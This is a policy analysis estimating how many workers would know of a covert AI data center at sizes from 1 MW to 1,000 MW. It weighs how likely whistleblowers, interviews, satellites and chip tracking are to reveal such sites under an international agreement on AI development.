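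Almost nobody in these groups could be sure that the site trains frontier models. Even in the high case, only the hardware and network staff and the 40 utility engineers, 140 people in total, might know both the user's name and that the site trains these models. The people who certainly know work for the AI developer, and the table leaves them out because they may never come to the site.

Uncertainty about the number of builders affects some rows much more than others. If 7,000 people built the campus instead of 12,000, the low count for recognizing a data center would fall from 8,800 to about 5,700. With 23,000 builders, it would rise to about 15,500. The low count for power would stay between about 750 and 1,000, because most of the people it includes are not builders.

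## How the number of witnesses changes with the size of the site

The estimate of 14,500 people is for a 1,000 MW campus, but an international agreement would probably have to cover much smaller sites. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ban on training runs of more than a trillion trillion (10²⁴) operations. By its figures, 1,000 H100-equivalents, which use about 1 MW, could reach that limit in 12 days. It would therefore require every group of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips, to be in a monitored facility.

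### What the proposals expect of workers

Scher and colleagues expect workers to be useful sources because data centers depend on "extensive human networks", from AI researchers and hardware vendors to air conditioning technicians. Inspectors could interview any of these people about undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues think that even a secret project that chose its staff for discretion and told each of them very little would need many people. They also expect countries to sign an agreement like theirs only if concern about AI is widespread, so some of the people on a secret project would probably share that concern.

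Inspectors have relied on human sources before. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists whistleblowers, spies and careless accomplices among the sources of information on secret treaty violations. It also notes that agreements called Additional Protocols give the International Atomic Energy Agency wide authority to interview people in a country's nuclear program.

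In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart give human intelligence their highest feasibility rating and estimate that states could put it in place in under a year. The rating means only that they know of no major technological obstacle, and it assumes political will on the scale of the US response to the September 11 attacks. They have low confidence in most of their ratings. A feasible method may still find little, so the rating is not evidence that human intelligence would reveal secret sites.

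*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of checks. Three use security features in the chips or devices attached to the chips, and the other three are whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Satellite images and public information only supplement these layers. Baker and colleagues argue that any one layer, fully implemented, could verify compliance by itself, and that the layers based on people could be ready soonest. But they say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programs would be, because that depends on "the number and loyalty of accomplices".

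Koopmanschap and Barten object that smaller sites have fewer witnesses. They employ fewer people, leave fewer traces, and can fit in a larger number of ordinary buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of an agreement to fail as the computing capacity needed for a violation shrinks. They cannot rule out a hidden site even at 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal.

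Scher and colleagues' ratings hardly reflect the fact that smaller sites have fewer witnesses. They rate each way of checking on another country for groups of chips from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16. Satellites are "very useful" at 10,000 and no longer get a rating at 100, while whistleblower programs are "very useful" at every size. Sixteen chips fit in two servers, and perhaps five people would know about them. A report from one of those five would be as valuable as any other, but a report is much less likely when five people know than when thousands do.

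None of these works gives a measured headcount for any site. Scher and colleagues are probably right about large campuses, and Koopmanschap and Barten about small ones. The size that separates the two depends on how quickly the headcount falls.

### From 1,000 MW down to 1 MW

The table makes the simplest assumption, that construction labor is proportional to power. It applies two coefficients, the CSIS figure of 5 person-years per MW and the 8 estimated for the reference campus, and scales the number of individual builders in the same way. Operating staff rises steadily from 28, the number needed to fill six posts around the clock, to 475 at the reference campus.

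| Facility power | H100-equivalents, with Blackwell chips | Person-years at 5 per MW | Person-years at 8 per MW | Different builders | Operating staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | about 1,000 | 5 | 8 | 7–23 | 28 |
| 10 MW | about 10,000 | 50 | 80 | 70–230 | 32 |
| 100 MW | about 100,000 | 500 | 800 | 700–2,300 | 73 |
| 1,000 MW | about 1 million | 5,000 | 8,000 | 7,000–23,000 | 475 |

The first row is the least reliable. Seven people could not build even a 1 MW data center, because the work still requires electricians, pipefitters, roofers, controls technicians and other trades. If 10 to 15 trades each send two to four people, the site needs 20 to 60 builders, most of whom stay only a few weeks.

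Twenty-eight operating staff, however, are too many for a 1 MW site. At the average wage required in Abilene, they would cost $1.6 million a year to look after about $30 million of buildings and equipment. A company or university with a cluster this small would presumably share guards and technicians with its other buildings, and might have only five people regularly working on it.

Headcount also does not grow in proportion to capacity at the largest sites in the table, where crews can move from one building to the next. This may partly explain why Abilene's reported headcount per MW is so much lower than Fairwater's. The labor estimates come from buildings of about 50 MW or more and from very large campuses, so the figures for 10 MW are extrapolations.

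As a site shrinks, the number of people off site probably falls faster than the number of builders. About 340 utility staff, regulators, officials and lenders might handle the reference campus, partly because it needs new power plants and grid studies. A new 1 MW customer seldom needs either. If 5 to 10 people approve its connection and permits, the total for a 1 MW site is roughly 30 to 100 people. That is 150 to 500 times fewer than at the reference campus, which uses 1,000 times as much power.

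Each person at a smaller site sees a larger part of it, though. At the reference campus, between 6% and 18% of the people involved could estimate its power. At a 1 MW site, any electrician who works on the main breaker can read the whole site's capacity off a label.

The electrician also has less reason to think that capacity is unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. A tip about a secret 1 MW site could easily be lost among reports about ordinary ones.

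The number of researchers who could serve as witnesses depends more on the project than on its power supply. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends anonymous channels for whistleblowers and interviews with researchers and people close to them. It also warns that AI research seems harder to detect than past secret weapons programs, since only chips and data centers take up much space and research needs relatively few chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that hundreds to thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier AI or to the design and manufacture of its chips, few enough for governments to track individually. At a small site, a researcher is probably a better source than a builder, and is much more likely to know what the chips are for.

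### The chance that someone speaks

A simple calculation can represent what Baker and colleagues call "number and loyalty." If *n* people know about a site and each independently has a probability *p* of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table uses rounded midpoints for builders and operating staff, and for the 1 MW site it includes the few people who approve the project.

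| Site | People | If 1 in 100 would report it | If 1 in 1,000 would | If 1 in 10,000 would |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 60 | 45% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 10 MW | 150 | 78% | 14% | 1.5% |
| 100 MW | 1,300 | over 99% | 73% | 12% |
| 1,000 MW | 12,500 | over 99% | over 99% | 71% |

A report has an even chance of emerging if about 1 in 18,000 people at the largest site is willing to speak, compared with about 1 in 200 at a 10 MW site. The case for human sources is therefore strong for gigawatt campuses unless nearly everyone there is loyal or afraid. At 10 MW, the case holds only if speaking out is fairly common among the workers.

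Nobody has measured *p* for data center workers. The two Abilene electricians who spoke to TIME despite their NDAs were at most about 1 in 4,000 of the people who had worked there, but this figure is a poor guide to an undeclared site. The true share may be higher, because many others might have talked if a reporter had asked them. It could also be lower at an undeclared site, where workers might risk prison for talking, which the electricians did not.

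The table is too optimistic because it assumes that people decide independently whether to speak. People on the same crew hear the same threats and often share the same loyalties, so a site might produce several reports or none. For a given average willingness to speak, this clustering lowers the chance of at least one report.

### Satellites and the 10 MW limit

Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can find on Joshua Clymer's program for identifying data centers. It identified every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. One of the 0.5 MW sites was a university cluster.

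This is good evidence that large sites are visible, but weak evidence for a limit at exactly 10 MW. With only four small sites, a classifier that could find half of them on average would still miss all four about 6% of the time. None of the misses was between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real limit could be lower. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. The figure also applies only to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Another uncertainty is how many warehouses and factories the classifier would mistakenly flag in a nationwide search.

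By the old rule of thumb, a 10 MW site holds 10,000 H100-equivalents. With Rubin chips, it would hold about twice as many. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that computing performance per watt had improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. If that continues, the computing capacity of a 10 MW site will double about every two and a half years.

Better algorithms make AI projects harder to detect, both by satellite and through human sources. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of about three each year. Combined with more efficient chips, that would cut the power needed about fourfold a year. A project that required 1,000 MW and 12,000 builders would need about 62 MW and 740 builders two years later. Scher and colleagues propose banning some AI research, partly to slow this decline.

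Satellites and human sources both become unreliable at around 10 MW. Satellite imagery doesn't depend on a technician being willing to talk, but someone still has to know where to point the satellite. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI expects some data centers to be so obscure that no news story, rumor or database mentions them, and thinks the many sites under 100 MW could together provide significant computing capacity. The Federation of American Scientists study recommends using satellite imagery alongside other methods.

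*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) considers power data and random inspections as ways to find small sites. It calculates how many inspections a year would give a 95% chance of finding at least one part of a secret network within two years, and compares that with the number the US workplace safety agency already carries out. An inspection can succeed even if every worker stays silent.

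Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for buildings, partly because one training run can use several data centers. Their example is 100,000 H100s divided equally among 20 sites. By the staffing formula above, one 130 MW site would need about 86 operating staff, whereas the 20 sites would need at least 560 between them. Dividing the work therefore creates more witnesses in total, but each can reveal only a twentieth of it.

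Chip records also give a rough upper limit on how many chips could be missing. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner. They expect that much of the rest could be traced too, which would leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

### The covert project in *AI 2040: Plan A*

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. One branch includes a covert project with roughly 500,000 H100-equivalents.

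That is at the cautious end of the group's estimates. A reader's comment on *Additional research for Plan A*, a follow-up post, quotes the scenario's supplement on covert projects. The supplement estimates that if China began a competent effort a year before the deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before accounting for the chance that someone detects the project later. In the post, the team describes the modeling as a best guess on which its members had different intuitions. Neither the post nor the scenario's announcement includes a staffing figure.

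At the old ratio of 1,000 H100-equivalents per MW, a site with 500,000 would use 500 MW of IT power, and the CSIS coefficient gives a workforce of 2,500 person-years. At the ratio Epoch AI expects for Rubin chips, the site would use about 190 MW, which gives 970 person-years. Both results are probably too low, because they leave out the electricity for cooling and use the lower labor coefficient. The last three columns instead use facility power of 1.3 times IT power, 8 person-years per MW and 12 builders per MW.

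| Chips | IT power | Person-years at CSIS's rate | Facility power | Person-years, corrected | Different builders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, by the old rule | 500 MW | 2,500 | 650 MW | 5,200 | 7,800 |
| Blackwell | 400 MW | 2,000 | 520 MW | 4,200 | 6,300 |
| Rubin | 190 MW | 970 | 250 MW | 2,000 | 3,000 |

The Rubin row is the most realistic for a project that starts in the late 2020s, and newer chips would reduce the numbers further. Running the site would take about another 140 people. If the shares estimated for the reference campus apply, between 300 and 1,900 of these 3,100 people could tell that the site held AI chips. For the median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents, all these figures would be about three times as high.

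A new 250 MW site is also 25 times larger than the smallest site that Clymer's classifier found reliably, so there would be a good chance of spotting it by satellite. Counting only the builders, the chance of at least one report is about 95% if 1 in 1,000 would speak, and about 26% if only 1 in 10,000 would. A project of this size looks hard to keep secret if its owner has to build the site from nothing and hire workers who are free to talk.

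### Existing buildings, existing staff and state control

A project in an existing building needs fewer builders because the foundations, walls and roof are already there. At the reference campus, the crews who build those parts, together with the smaller trades, account for roughly a quarter to a half of the labor. If the building is already a data center, much of the electrical and cooling work is done too.

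Ordinary upgrades can increase computing capacity without a matching amount of construction. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW of IT power, and projects 904,000 on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. At the site's present ratio of computing capacity to power, the added capacity would need about 840 MW more, but the projected increase is only 158 MW. Google will probably replace older chips as well as add new ones, which takes rack crews and technicians but few builders.

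Using existing staff also lowers the number of witnesses. An owner who already employs guards, electricians and technicians has fewer people to recruit, so fewer outsiders learn that the project exists. Long-serving employees may be more loyal than a contractor's crew that stays for three months, or may have more to lose.

State control of labor mainly affects workers' willingness to speak. A worker whose employer, landlord and police all answer to the same government risks much more by speaking than an electrician in Texas who breaks an NDA. That could move a 1,000 MW site from the middle column of the probability table to the last one, or beyond it. Baker and colleagues consider how to protect whistleblowers from suppression by their own state, and Scher and colleagues suggest that national leaders could present reporting as a patriotic duty. Such an appeal only works if the leaders want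 the agreement to succeed, which a government running a secret site does not.

Interviews avoid part of this problem because the inspector chooses whom to question, so workers do not have to come forward themselves. But interviews are less reliable when people lie well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends research into lie detection for high-risk researchers and for officials likely to know about covert projects. Baker and colleagues also see some promise in lie detection, but warn that governments could abuse it.

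Reusing an existing building reduces the number of construction workers much more than the number of people who know what the site is for. Workers still have to install the racks, replace failed chips and run the training jobs. At such a site, inspectors would learn more from the hardware technicians and researchers than from the construction crews, on whom most of the headcounts are based.
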